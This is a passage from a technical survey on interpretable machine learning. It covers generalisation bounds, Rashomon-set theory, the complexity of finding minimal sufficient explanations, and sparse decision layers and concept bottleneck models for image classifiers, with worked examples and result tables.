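The approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the set. Restricting the set can raise this error by excluding that classifier, but cannot lower it. The estimation error arises because a limited sample can make a worse classifier look best, and it tends to fall when the set shrinks. Its standard upper bound grows with $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way.

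An invented example shows both effects. Four yes/no inputs, A to D, give 16 equally common profiles. The more likely label matches A in 14 profiles and is the opposite of A in the other two, one for each value of A. In every profile, 20% of cases have the less likely label. The full set of classifiers contains all 65,536 ways to assign a label to each profile (VC dimension 16). The readable subset contains the four classifiers that use no input except A (VC dimension 2).

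| | Approximation error | Total error, 1 example per profile | Total error, 3 examples per profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 20.0% | 32.0% | 26.2% |
| Rules using A alone | 27.5% | 30.9% | 27.8% |

With one example per profile, the full set fits the noise, which adds 12 points of estimation error. The rules using A pool eight examples for each value of A, so they add only 3.4 points, and the restriction helps. With three examples per profile, the estimation error falls to 6.2 points for the full set and 0.3 points for the rules using A. The restriction now hurts, and more data will not help, because the error of the rules using A can never fall below 27.5%.

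Dziugaite and colleagues caution that the bound can shrink like $d/m$ instead of $\sqrt{d/m}$ when the full set can solve the problem almost perfectly. Ignoring constants, a full set with $d = 100$ and 10,000 examples then has a bound of 0.01. A readable subset with $d = 4$ that can't solve the problem keeps the slower rate, so its bound is 0.02. A restriction is therefore least likely to help where a complex model is nearly always right.

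A restriction can also make training computationally harder. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "these conditions all hold, or those do, or those do", with three alternatives. Even if such a rule fits the data perfectly, no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. Polynomial-time learning becomes possible if the learner may instead output a long list of three-way conditions. With $n$ yes/no inputs there are up to $(2n)^3$ such conditions, or 8,000 for ten inputs. This longer form needs more examples and is harder to read.

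The model treats interpretability as a yes-or-no property of a whole classifier, so it does not cover short explanations of single decisions. It also requires that the training examples not affect whether a classifier counts as interpretable, which excludes cases where a developer fits a classifier, looks at it and then decides whether it is readable enough.

### When a simple model is nearly as good

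The restriction costs little if some readable classifier is almost as accurate as the best one. Rudin's "myth" claim amounts to saying that this is common, and Rudin and several colleagues have tried to prove when it happens. Their starting point is the Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's film in which four people describe the same crimes differently. It contains every model whose training loss $\hat L$ is within a margin $\theta$ of the lowest in its class $\mathcal{F}$:

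$$\hat R_{\text{set}}(\mathcal{F},\theta) = \{f\in\mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\hat L(g) + \theta\}.$$

The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in $\mathcal{F}$ that belong to the Rashomon set. Intuitively, if many different models are good, some of them are probably simple.

One theorem in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) assumes that some simple model's error on new data is within a given margin of the lowest in the complex class. It shows that a developer who searches only the simple class will then do well. For example, with a million simple models, 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, there is a 95% probability that the best simple model's training error exceeds that lowest error by at most the margin plus 1.2 percentage points. Nobody can check the assumption, because it concerns error on unseen data.

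Another theorem treats the simple class as a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of complex models are good, a sample of 500 has an over 99% chance of including a good one. But for decision trees of depth seven, Semenova and colleagues measured the fraction of good models at around $10^{-39}$, even on the datasets where it was "large". At that fraction, the sample would need on the order of $10^{39}$ models. The theorem is useful for intuition, but it can't explain why short models do well on those datasets.

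The most informative theorem uses geometry instead of chance, and it needs three conditions:

1. The loss is smooth, so that a small change to a model changes its loss by a limited amount.
2. Every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance $\delta$ of it.
3. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole balls of radius $\delta$.

Each ball then contains a simple model, and non-overlapping balls contain different ones. There are therefore at least as many good simple models as there are non-overlapping balls that fit into the Rashomon set. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents the same argument in plainer language.

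The result depends mostly on the second condition. If the best complex model has a simple neighbour and the loss is smooth, that neighbour is nearly as good, however few other good models there are. The usefulness of this result depends on how small $\delta$ can be for a class of models that people can read. Semenova and colleagues list known results from approximation theory, including one for functions made of $N$ constant pieces, such as decision trees with $N$ leaves. For a function of $d$ inputs, the guaranteed distance shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$. Halving it takes four times as many pieces with two inputs and about a million times as many with 20. Real data may require far fewer pieces, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that a short tree will be enough.

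Their experiments covered 38 tabular datasets and five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees. Wherever the measured ratio was large, all five reached similar accuracy, within about five points, but the algorithms sometimes also agreed when the ratio was small. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several algorithms and taking similar results as a sign that a simple model may exist. This check is easy and sensible, but similar results are only a hint. The margin $\theta$ was also five points, which is larger than many of the accuracy gaps disputed in the previous section.

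### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute the large Rashomon sets of many tabular datasets to random variation in the labels. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested within two years depends partly on unrecorded events.

The argument has four steps. First, noise raises the variance of the loss. For example, if a model errs on 10% of cases and 20% of labels then flip at random, its error rate rises to 26% and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Second, higher variance widens the gap between training error and error on new data. Third, an analyst who notices this gap during validation switches to a simpler class of models. Fourth, a larger share of the models in the simpler class are good.

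Semenova, Chen and colleagues prove the last step for decision trees, calling a tree "good" if it performs nearly as well as the best tree of the same depth. They make two main assumptions. The first is that every leaf of every good tree classifies at least $\theta n$ more of the $n$ training examples correctly than incorrectly, which is ten more when $n = 1000$ and $\theta = 0.01$. The second is that there are enough uninformative features that trees using only those features do badly. Under these assumptions, the share of good trees is higher at depth $d$ than at depth $d+1$. This doesn't prove that shallow trees match deep ones, because each tree is compared only with the best tree of its own depth. The analyst's validation results have to show that. In experiments, cross-validation chose shallower trees as noise increased. The researchers acknowledge that experiments, more than tight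 theoretical bounds, support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that very complex networks dominate in image recognition and language. Image recognition has almost no label noise, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. Rudin argues that such networks have made no progress on noisy problems "because they can't". The TabArena results count against this as a general rule for tables, since neural networks and tabular foundation models lead that benchmark. Because image labels have so little noise, the noise argument gives no reason to expect a short and accurate image classifier. *Interpretable Machine Learning* points to interpretable vision networks that matched their unconstrained versions, but no theorem predicted these individual successes.

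### Finding the shortest reason after training

A developer who keeps a complex model can still look for a short explanation of each prediction. The obvious target is the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of inputs that determines the prediction while the others vary. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) distinguish three ways the other inputs may vary and prove how hard finding the smallest sufficient reason is for each. Their theorem covers networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the table, $n$ is the number of inputs and $\epsilon$ is any positive number.

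| Kind of sufficiency | What the other inputs do | Finding a smallest reason | Still hard to approximate within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | take fixed reference values | NP-complete | $n^{1-\epsilon}$ |
| Robust | take any values within a set distance of the original | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ |
| Probabilistic | vary at random, and the prediction must hold with a set probability | $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-hard | $n^{1-\epsilon}$ |

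NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check. The question "Is there a baseline sufficient reason with at most five inputs?" is in NP because anyone given the five inputs can check them by running the network once. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would give polynomial-time methods for all of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The SEV⁺ count from the previous section is the size of a smallest baseline reason, so the NP-completeness result applies to it.

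With robust sufficiency, checking even one proposed subset of inputs is hard, because the prediction must hold for every allowed setting of the other inputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that a single such check, called a verification query, is NP-complete. The full problem asks whether there is a subset that guarantees the prediction for all settings of the other inputs, and this "there is, for all" pattern defines $\Sigma_2^P$. Even a computer that could answer each "for all" question instantly would still have to do an NP search over subsets.

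PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of all random outcomes have some property, which requires a kind of counting. $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$ adds a search to this counting, such as finding a subset that keeps the prediction in at least 95% of random draws. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, whether or not it belongs to the class itself.

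The last column of the table shows that settling for a fairly short reason doesn't remove the difficulty. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the factors are about 4,000 for baseline and probabilistic reasons and 40 for robust ones. Handing over the entire input is never worse than a factor of $n$, so for baseline and probabilistic reasons, a fast method can guarantee hardly anything better than that. (The theorem is about how difficulty grows with $n$, so these figures only illustrate the scale.)

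### What the hardness results leave open

These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast and correct for every network and every input, under the usual assumptions about these complexity classes. The proofs use networks built to encode hard logic or graph problems, and a network trained on loan records may be very different. On the German credit data from the previous section, the smallest baseline reason had an average of 1.04 of the 20 features. If one or two features suffice, testing every single feature and every pair takes 210 runs, although there are over a million possible subsets.

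Heuristics also fall outside the theorem because they guarantee less. A common one starts with all the inputs and drops each in turn if the rest are still sufficient. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if A holds or if B and C both hold, and all three hold. If the method tries A first, it drops A and then has to keep both B and C, although A alone would have been sufficient. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation needed for the checks by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose output range contains the original's. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly limit the running time of heuristics, but they note that many existing ones scale badly or rely on strong assumptions.

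The difficulty of finding a short explanation also depends on the form of the model, but it can be hard even when the model is readable. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) recounts earlier proofs that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree. The problem is easier for a neural additive model, which adds up the outputs of one small network per input. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies this case, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that finding a smallest robust reason for these models takes a number of verification queries that grows only linearly with the number of inputs.

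This is possible because the effects of the inputs add up separately. Suppose a score is 1.0 above the threshold, and letting each of four inputs vary could lower it by at most 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The last three can lower it by only 0.9 in total, which cannot change the prediction, so the first input is a sufficient reason by itself. To find the smallest reason, one lets inputs vary in order from the smallest possible effect to the largest, as long as their total effect is too small to change the prediction. The inputs that remain fixed are the reason. Once the model includes terms that combine several inputs, the effects no longer add up separately. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* proves that the problem is then $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, as it is for a general network, even if each term combines only a small fixed number of inputs. Restricting a model's form therefore has a concrete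 advantage that does not depend on how easily a person reads the curves.

Bassan and colleagues instead train the network to mark a sufficient reason with each prediction, with an L1 penalty to keep the marked set small. This avoids the search, but it does not show that the marked set is the smallest. Proving that a set of 12 inputs is the smallest would require showing that no set of 11 or fewer is sufficient, which is the original hard problem. For robust sufficiency, even confirming that the 12 inputs are sufficient requires a verification query.

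### Sparse attributions from adversarial training

Training can also shorten post-hoc explanations without an explicit sparsity penalty. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) analyse adversarial training, originally meant to protect classifiers from tampering, in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. The method replaces each training input with the version that raises the loss most when each feature can change by at most $\varepsilon$.

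Take a one-layer model with weights $w$, a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and a loss $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$ that increases as the score $w\cdot x$ moves away from the label. The adversary shifts each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, which costs $\varepsilon|w_i|$ for feature $i$. The loss becomes

$$g\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y\,w\cdot x\big).$$

The L1 norm now appears inside the loss. An ordinary L1 penalty applies the same pressure toward sparsity for every example, but here the pressure is strongest for examples that the model gets wrong or barely gets right, because a convex $g$ is steepest there.

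The main theorem describes only the average effect of one training step, so it does not determine the weights at the end of training. A feature's strength is the average of $y x_i$, with $x_i$ centred midway between its two class averages. If the feature is independent of the others given the label, its weight shrinks on average whenever $\varepsilon$ exceeds its strength. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a feature of strength 0.05 loses weight on average, while one of strength 0.4 can still gain it. This resembles soft-thresholding, with $\varepsilon$ in the role of $\lambda$.

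Integrated gradients, a common post-hoc method, adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. In a one-layer model, each feature's attribution is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so a small weight leads to a small attribution, or to zero if the weight is zero.

Chalasani and colleagues measured sparseness with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a few features hold most of the attribution. The table gives the gain in Gini index over ordinary training and the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for integrated gradients.

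| Dataset | Adversarial: gain | Accuracy lost | L1: gain | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom (table) | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase (table) | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

They also varied $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ to plot accuracy against sparseness for four datasets, and report that adversarial training did better on all four, especially on images. At the settings in the table, though, L1 looks at least as good on Spambase, where it achieved nearly the same gain in sparseness while losing much less accuracy. The models for the two tables have one layer, as the theorem requires, but adversarial training's large advantage is on deep image networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In those networks, an L1 penalty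 on the weights does not directly make attributions sparse, so a developer who wants short attributions may be penalising the wrong quantity. The Gini index measures only how concentrated an attribution is, so a high score doesn't show that the attribution is faithful.

### A guarantee for a fixed number of inputs

*Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees* (Ledent and Liu, 2025) introduces SparXnet, which builds the explanation length into the architecture. The user chooses the number of pathways, $K$, instead of a penalty strength. Each pathway uses a softmax to put nearly all its weight on one input, passes that input through its own small network, and adds the result to a weighted sum. A reader can plot each pathway as a curve.

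The number of examples needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best SparXnet model provably grows roughly as $KL^2/\epsilon^2$, where $K$ is the number of pathways and $L$ limits how steep the curves can be. Doubling the number of pathways therefore roughly doubles the data needed, while the data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate inputs. The number of weights in the small networks does not affect it.

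This theorem bounds only the estimation error, not the approximation error, which is how far the best SparXnet model falls short of an unrestricted network. The constants are also very large. With five pathways, 100 inputs, 10,000 examples and the formula's other constants set to 1, the bound on the gap is about 500, for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only at roughly 40 billion examples. The theorem is therefore useful for describing how data needs grow, but it can't provide a meaningful guarantee for a model trained on a real table.

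The experiments are more encouraging. On an invented task with one useful input and five noisy ones, SparXnet's average squared error was 0.005, against 0.42 for an ordinary network. On six real datasets, Ledent and Liu compared AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. SparXnet beat the ordinary network on five but trailed XGBoost on all six, by 0.006 to 0.097. On heart disease it came fourth, with 0.853 against 0.945 for logistic regression, although Ledent and Liu describe it as consistently in the top three. They warn that the softmax does not always select a single input. When it doesn't, a pathway's curve shows the effect of a blend of inputs, and $K$ understates how many the reader has to consider.

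## Training experiments with sparse final layers over features and concepts

Researchers have trained many image classifiers that are both accurate and short, though they are short only in the last step of the computation. The theorems in the previous section gave no particular reason to expect such classifiers. Much of this work uses a procedure that Wong and colleagues developed for giving a trained network a sparse decision layer.

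### Fitting a path of sparse layers

Wong and colleagues freeze the weights of the feature extractor. They run every training image through it, store the features, and rescale each feature to zero mean and unit variance. They then fit a linear classifier to the rescaled features with an elastic net penalty. Without rescaling, the penalty would favour features with large values, because such features can change the score with a small weight.

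Instead of settling on one $\lambda$, they fit 100 layers, from the strongest penalty to the weakest. The first $\lambda$ is the smallest one that keeps every weight at zero. For linear regression with centred labels, it is

$$\frac{\max_j |c_j|}{\alpha},$$

where $c_j$ is the average, over the training examples, of feature $j$ times the label. This average is furthest from zero for the feature most correlated with the label, so that feature is the first to get a nonzero weight. Each later $\lambda$ is about 7% smaller than the one before, and the last is a thousandth of the first. Every fit starts from the previous layer's weights, which are usually close to the new solution.

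Their solver, GLM-SAGA, repeats two steps at each $\lambda$:

1. Take a small batch of examples and move the weights in the direction that lowers the prediction error. A batch gives only a noisy estimate of this direction, so the solver corrects it with the most recent gradient it has stored for each example.
2. Shrink every weight $\beta$ to
$$\frac{\text{sign}(\beta)\cdot\max(|\beta| - \gamma\lambda\alpha,\ 0)}{1+\gamma\lambda(1-\alpha)},$$
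where $\gamma$ is the size of the step.

The second step soft-thresholds the weights, then shrinks them slightly by division to account for the squared part of the penalty. With $\gamma = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.99$, a weight of 0.005 becomes exactly 0 and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.490. The solver stores only the prediction errors, one number per class and image, because storing full gradients for more than a million images would take far too much memory. In a linear model, each gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the features, so the solver can compute it from the stored errors.

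On 50,000 images with 2,048 features each, GLM-SAGA computed the whole path in 33 minutes on a graphics card. The standard solver, glmnet, took almost 13 hours on an ordinary processor, although it was faster than GLM-SAGA for 1,000 or 2,000 images. GLM-SAGA took about six hours to compute the path for ImageNet.

Wong and colleagues hold out 10% of the training data and choose the sparsest layer on the path whose accuracy on that data is within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, the original dense layer classifies 74.03% of test images correctly and the sparse one 72.24%, with roughly 20 features per class instead of 2,048. The sparse layer still has about 20,000 nonzero weights in total, so a person can read the weights for one class but hardly those for the whole layer.

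The change in accuracy varies a lot between tasks. On Places-10, a set of ten kinds of scene such as ski slopes and hotel rooms, accuracy fell from 83.30% to 77.40%. On insulting comments, it rose from 72.72% to 77.14%.

### Why trimming a dense layer is different

A developer could skip training a sparse layer and list the ten largest weights of the dense layer for each class. To test how much the model's accuracy depends on such weights, Wong and colleagues measured accuracy after setting all weights except the largest $k$ to zero, and again after setting only the largest $k$ to zero. The table shows accuracy in percent, with $k = 10$ for images and $k = 5$ for text.

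| Task | Dense: all | Top $k$ | Rest | Sparse: all | Top $k$ | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| ImageNet, wider network | 77.07 | 72.42 | 48.75 | 73.48 | 73.45 | 0.91 |
| Places-10 | 83.30 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
| Film reviews | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |
| Insulting comments | 72.72 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 77.14 | 75.80 | 50.00 |

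On ImageNet, the top ten features give 58.46% accuracy in the dense layer and 69.78% in the sparse one, even though both layers use the same extractor. The sparse layer does better because training fits its remaining weights without the others, while the dense layer's other weights are deleted after training. Suppose a dense layer computes $1.0A - 0.8B$, and features $A$ and $B$ nearly always have the same value. Together they add about $0.2A$ to the score. Deleting the smaller weight leaves $1.0A$, which is five times too much. Training with a sparsity penalty could also drop $B$, but it would then reduce the weight on $A$ to about 0.2.

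The result is most striking for the film reviews, where the dense layer does little better than guessing when it uses only the five features with the largest weights, and loses almost no accuracy when those five are removed. An explanation that listed them would therefore consist of features that barely affect the model's accuracy.

Wong and colleagues say that the top features of dense layers "consistently" fail to capture the model's performance, but their own results contain an exception. On Places-10, the trimmed dense layer scores slightly higher than the full one and six points higher than the sparse layer. In the wider ImageNet network, the two trimmed layers differ by only one point. It therefore makes sense to run this cheap test before training a sparse layer. (Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal predictions, so someone who wants to use the trimmed list as an explanation should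 also measure its fidelity.)

The regularisation path also ranks features by the order in which they get nonzero weights. Wong and colleagues found that early features looked more closely related to the class. But a feature may enter late only because a near-duplicate entered first.

### Five features per class

Twenty features are still a lot to keep in mind, so Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, aim for an average of at most five per class. They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle seven items at once, plus or minus two. With a frozen feature extractor, this limit lowers ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 62.2%. They therefore hold the sparse layer fixed and continue training the extractor, so that the features adapt to the few connections.

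They also build versions with only 50 features in total. They select these by running a form of GLM-SAGA that penalises all of a feature's weights together, adding the one feature with nonzero weights, and repeating until they have 50. The results below are accuracies in percent for a ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Dense | 5 of 2,048, frozen | 5 of 2,048, fine-tuned | 5 of 50, frozen | 5 of 50, fine-tuned |
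|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 62.2 | 76.7 | 44.8 | 72.8 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 86.6 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| NABirds (555 kinds of bird) | 84.4 | 81.0 | 84.0 | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| Aircraft | 91.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 90.1 |
| Cars | 93.6 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 92.0 |

Fine-tuning recovers nearly all the lost accuracy when each class can choose from all 2,048 features. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned model is more accurate than the dense network, but the dense network was pretrained and not trained further, so the extra training may account for some of the gain. But with a different extractor, DenseNet121, fine-tuning on NABirds reduced accuracy from 72.8% to 64.6% when all features were available. With 50 features, it raised accuracy from 71.0% to 80.5%.

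Limiting each class to five of the 2,048 features works well, but unless the total is also restricted, every class can have features of its own. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser et al., 2025) reports that GLM-SAGA, limited to five features per class, used 809 different features for the 200 bird species. Such a layer has at most about 1,000 nonzero weights, so the average feature is used for barely more than one species. A feature that responds to a single species is a detector for that species, and saying that the model predicted a cardinal because its cardinal detector responded explains little. With 50 features in total, the average feature has to be used for 20 species. There are still over two million ways to choose five features out of 50, so every species can have its own combination.

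With so few features, redundancy is expensive. The *Take 5* models therefore have an extra loss term during the initial training, which rewards features for responding to different places in the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{\text{positions } p}\ \max_{l}\ \hat{s}^{\,l}_{p}.$$

Here $\hat{s}^{\,l}_p$ is the share of feature $l$'s response at position $p$, scaled by how active the feature is and how much it counts for the predicted class. If two features have a scale of 1 and each responds at a single position, the sum of the maxima is 1 when the positions are the same and 2 when they differ, and the larger sum gives the lower loss. On CUB, this term raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned five-feature model from 85.3% to 86.5%. But features that respond in different places can still represent the same concept, and one place can have several concepts, such as the colour and the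 shape of a beak.

Fine-tuning also changes what a reader can learn from the short list. If the extractor is frozen, a small loss of accuracy shows that a few existing features already contained most of the information the decision layer needed. If the extractor can adapt, it can do more to separate the classes before the readable layer begins. The list is still short, but the opaque part may have become more important. The new layer also does not explain the original network, because the features have changed.

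### Fixing the length in advance

The QPM model (short for Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model) does without a sparsity penalty on the decision layer. It gives every class exactly five of 50 features, and each connection is either 1 or 0. A discrete optimisation program finds the connections by maximising

$$\sum_{c,d} a_{cd}\,w_{cd}\,s_d \;-\; \sum_{d,d'} r_{dd'}\,s_d\,s_{d'} \;+\; \sum_d b_d\,s_d,$$

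where $s_d$ is 1 if the program selects feature $d$, and $w_{cd}$ is 1 if it assigns feature $d$ to class $c$. The number $a_{cd}$ is the correlation between the feature and the class, $r_{dd'}$ measures how similar two features are, and $b_d$ favours features that respond in a small area. No two classes may have the same five features. The extractor then goes through fine-tuning as before.

A class score is now just the sum of five feature values, so two classes are easy to compare because their shared features cancel out. In one example, the model distinguishes a Rottweiler from a Dobermann only by the head. In the *Take 5* models, by contrast, weights differ in size, each class has its own constant, and some classes use more features than others. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues report that the new model is more accurate than earlier compact models and narrows the gap to black boxes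 without closing it.

*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) applies the same kind of layer to DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels, which stays frozen. A small trainable network turns DINOv2's output for each image patch into new features, which the model averages over the image. Two L1 penalties reduce the feature values and the features' responses to the background. The model distinguishes Brewer's blackbird from the rusty blackbird by one feature that responds to the beak, which ornithologists also use to tell them apart. The other four features are the same for both species.

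Zimmermann and colleagues report that their model, with only five features per class, is more accurate than a linear probe, a dense linear layer trained directly on DINOv2's output. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that sparsity improved accuracy, because the small network between DINOv2 and the final layer can compute things that a linear probe can't.

### Layers over named concepts

Someone still has to work out what each of the 50 features means. When Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn compared their features with the bird attributes annotated in CUB, some matched a colour or a needle-shaped bill, and others matched no particular attribute. Concept bottleneck models avoid this problem by training each score to represent a named concept. The final layer can be the same elastic-net layer as before, with concept scores as inputs.

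In the earliest of these models, from 2020, people chose and annotated the concepts. A comparison in *Take 5* gives an idea of how much accuracy this loses on CUB. With the same type of extractor, a dense network reached 82.3%, a model with five unnamed features per class reached 80.3%, and a concept bottleneck model reached 80.1% when all its parts were trained together and 76.0% when they were trained separately. Both versions of the concept model used all 112 concepts for every class, so their explanations had named concepts but weren't short.

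Annotation is expensive, so the label-free models mentioned earlier use a language model to list concepts that might be useful for each class. This scales to ImageNet, but the concepts may not be visible in the images or detectable by the extractor. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* found suggestions such as "warm to the touch" for photographs of skin lesions.

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) reverse the order by looking for concepts that the network already has and then naming them. They train a sparse autoencoder on the features of CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same space. They name each unit of the autoencoder after whichever of the 20,000 most frequent English words is closest to the unit's direction in that space. A linear layer with an L1 penalty then predicts the class. The resulting model, DN-CBM, reached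 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet with one version of CLIP and 79.5% with another, compared with 73.3% and 80.2% for linear probes.

Named concepts also let people edit the model. Rao and colleagues trained a version with five concepts per class on photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. On test images without this pattern, its accuracy was 82.8%. After they removed every concept unrelated to birds, accuracy rose to 89.4% overall and from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds on land.

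The 2026 model M-CBM, from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, also starts with a sparse autoencoder, but it works with any image classifier and doesn't use the autoencoder's units as its concepts directly:

1. Train the autoencoder on the features of a black-box classifier and discard units that are rarely active.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a unit strongly and ten that don't, and ask it to name the difference.
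3. Have GPT-4.1 mark whether the named concept is present in about 1,000 images.
4. Train a new layer to predict these marks from the frozen features, and fit the final layer to its scores with GLM-SAGA.

Steps 3 and 4 exist because a name is only a guess about what a unit responds to. The new layer is trained on labels that GPT-4.1 assigned using the name, so its scores should match the name better. The labels for ImageNet's 2,648 concepts cost about $370.

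### Two ways to count concepts

DN-CBM's accuracy on ImageNet is hard to interpret by itself because the comparison didn't fix the length of the explanation. A dense layer over enough concepts can reconstruct the extractor's original features and recover most of the black box's accuracy, whatever the concepts are called. Models with random words as concepts do surprisingly well for this reason, as a later section describes. A fair comparison has to hold the number of concepts constant.

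The number of effective concepts, NEC, counts nonzero weights. With $K$ concepts, $C$ classes and weights $W_{kr}$ from concept $k$ to class $r$, it is

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{W_{kr}\neq 0\}.$$

This works less well when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows 15 nonzero weights, so the whole model can use at most 15 concepts. But a class may need many concepts if its members look different from each other, even if each image needs only a few. For example, ImageNet's pineapple images include peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field.

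The number of contributing concepts, NCC, therefore counts per decision. The contribution of concept $k$ to the score of class $r$ for image $i$ is the absolute value of the concept's score times its weight:

$$u^{(i)}_{k,r} = \left|g_k(x_i)\cdot W_{kr}\right|.$$

Sort these contributions from largest to smallest, and write $u^{(i)}_{(s),r}$ for the one in place $s$. For a coverage level $\tau$ and $N$ images,

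$$\text{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\min\left\{\kappa : \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa}u^{(i)}_{(s),r}\ \ge\ \tau\sum_{k=1}^{K}u^{(i)}_{k,r}\right\}.$$

Suppose six concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a class score, for a total of 10. Covering 95% of the score requires 9.5. The running totals are 4, 7, 9 and 9.6, so the count for this image and class is 4. It would be 3 at 90% coverage and 6 at 100%. NEC would also be 6 for this class if no other concepts have nonzero weights for it.

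An NCC of 5 is an average, so some decisions need more than five concepts. The concepts left out can still affect a close decision. In the example, they contribute up to 0.4, which is enough to change the prediction if the runner-up class is less than 0.4 behind.

### Accuracy at the same length

The table shows the M-CBM comparison at 95% coverage, in percent. "Average" is the mean accuracy at NCC levels of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. VLG-CBM gets its concepts from a language model and labels them with an object detector. The variant shown here checks every concept on all images, which would have taken about 300 days of GPU time for ImageNet.

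| Model | CUB, NCC 5 | Average | Skin lesions, NCC 5 | Average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.67 | | 79.37 | | 76.15 | |
| M-CBM | 73.70 | 74.18 | 72.75 | 75.51 | 72.18 | 73.64 |
| VLG-CBM (variant) | 69.12 | 72.25 | 64.55 | 72.61 | – | – |
| Label-free | 58.08 | 71.09 | 61.44 | 67.55 | 62.20 | 69.08 |
| DN-CBM, larger CLIP | 48.12 | 66.19 | 43.92 | 56.08 | 60.23 | 69.98 |
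| DN-CBM, smaller CLIP | 38.21 | 48.98 | 35.38 | 54.61 | 46.71 | 57.24 |

With about five concepts per decision, M-CBM is 3.0 points behind the black box on CUB, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions. At the looser average setting, the gaps shrink to 2.5, 2.5 and 3.9 points. The older models gain much more from longer explanations; the label-free model, for instance, improves by 13 points on CUB.

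DN-CBM shows most clearly why length has to be part of the comparison. On ImageNet it was within a point of the linear probes when its explanations could have any length, and at an NCC of 5 it falls 20 and 27 points behind them. Its concepts come from a general collection of captioned images, so a handful of them may not be enough to describe one class. (The black-box row isn't the right reference for DN-CBM, since its extractor is CLIP.)

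M-CBM's lead depends heavily on GPT-4.1. When an open-weight model, InternVL3.5, did the naming and labelling instead, M-CBM's accuracy on ImageNet at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.18% to 56.76%, below the label-free model's. InternVL3.5 gave many units nearly identical names, so merging left 1,768 concepts instead of 2,648. On CUB and skin lesions, the drop was smaller and M-CBM stayed ahead.

M-CBM also scores lower at an NEC of 5 than at an NCC of 5. It gets 72.54% on CUB and 71.23% on ImageNet, each about a point less, and 69.38% on skin lesions, 3.4 points less. The skin lesion dataset has only seven classes, and an NEC of 5 left the model with 29 usable concepts, compared with 47 at an NCC of 5.

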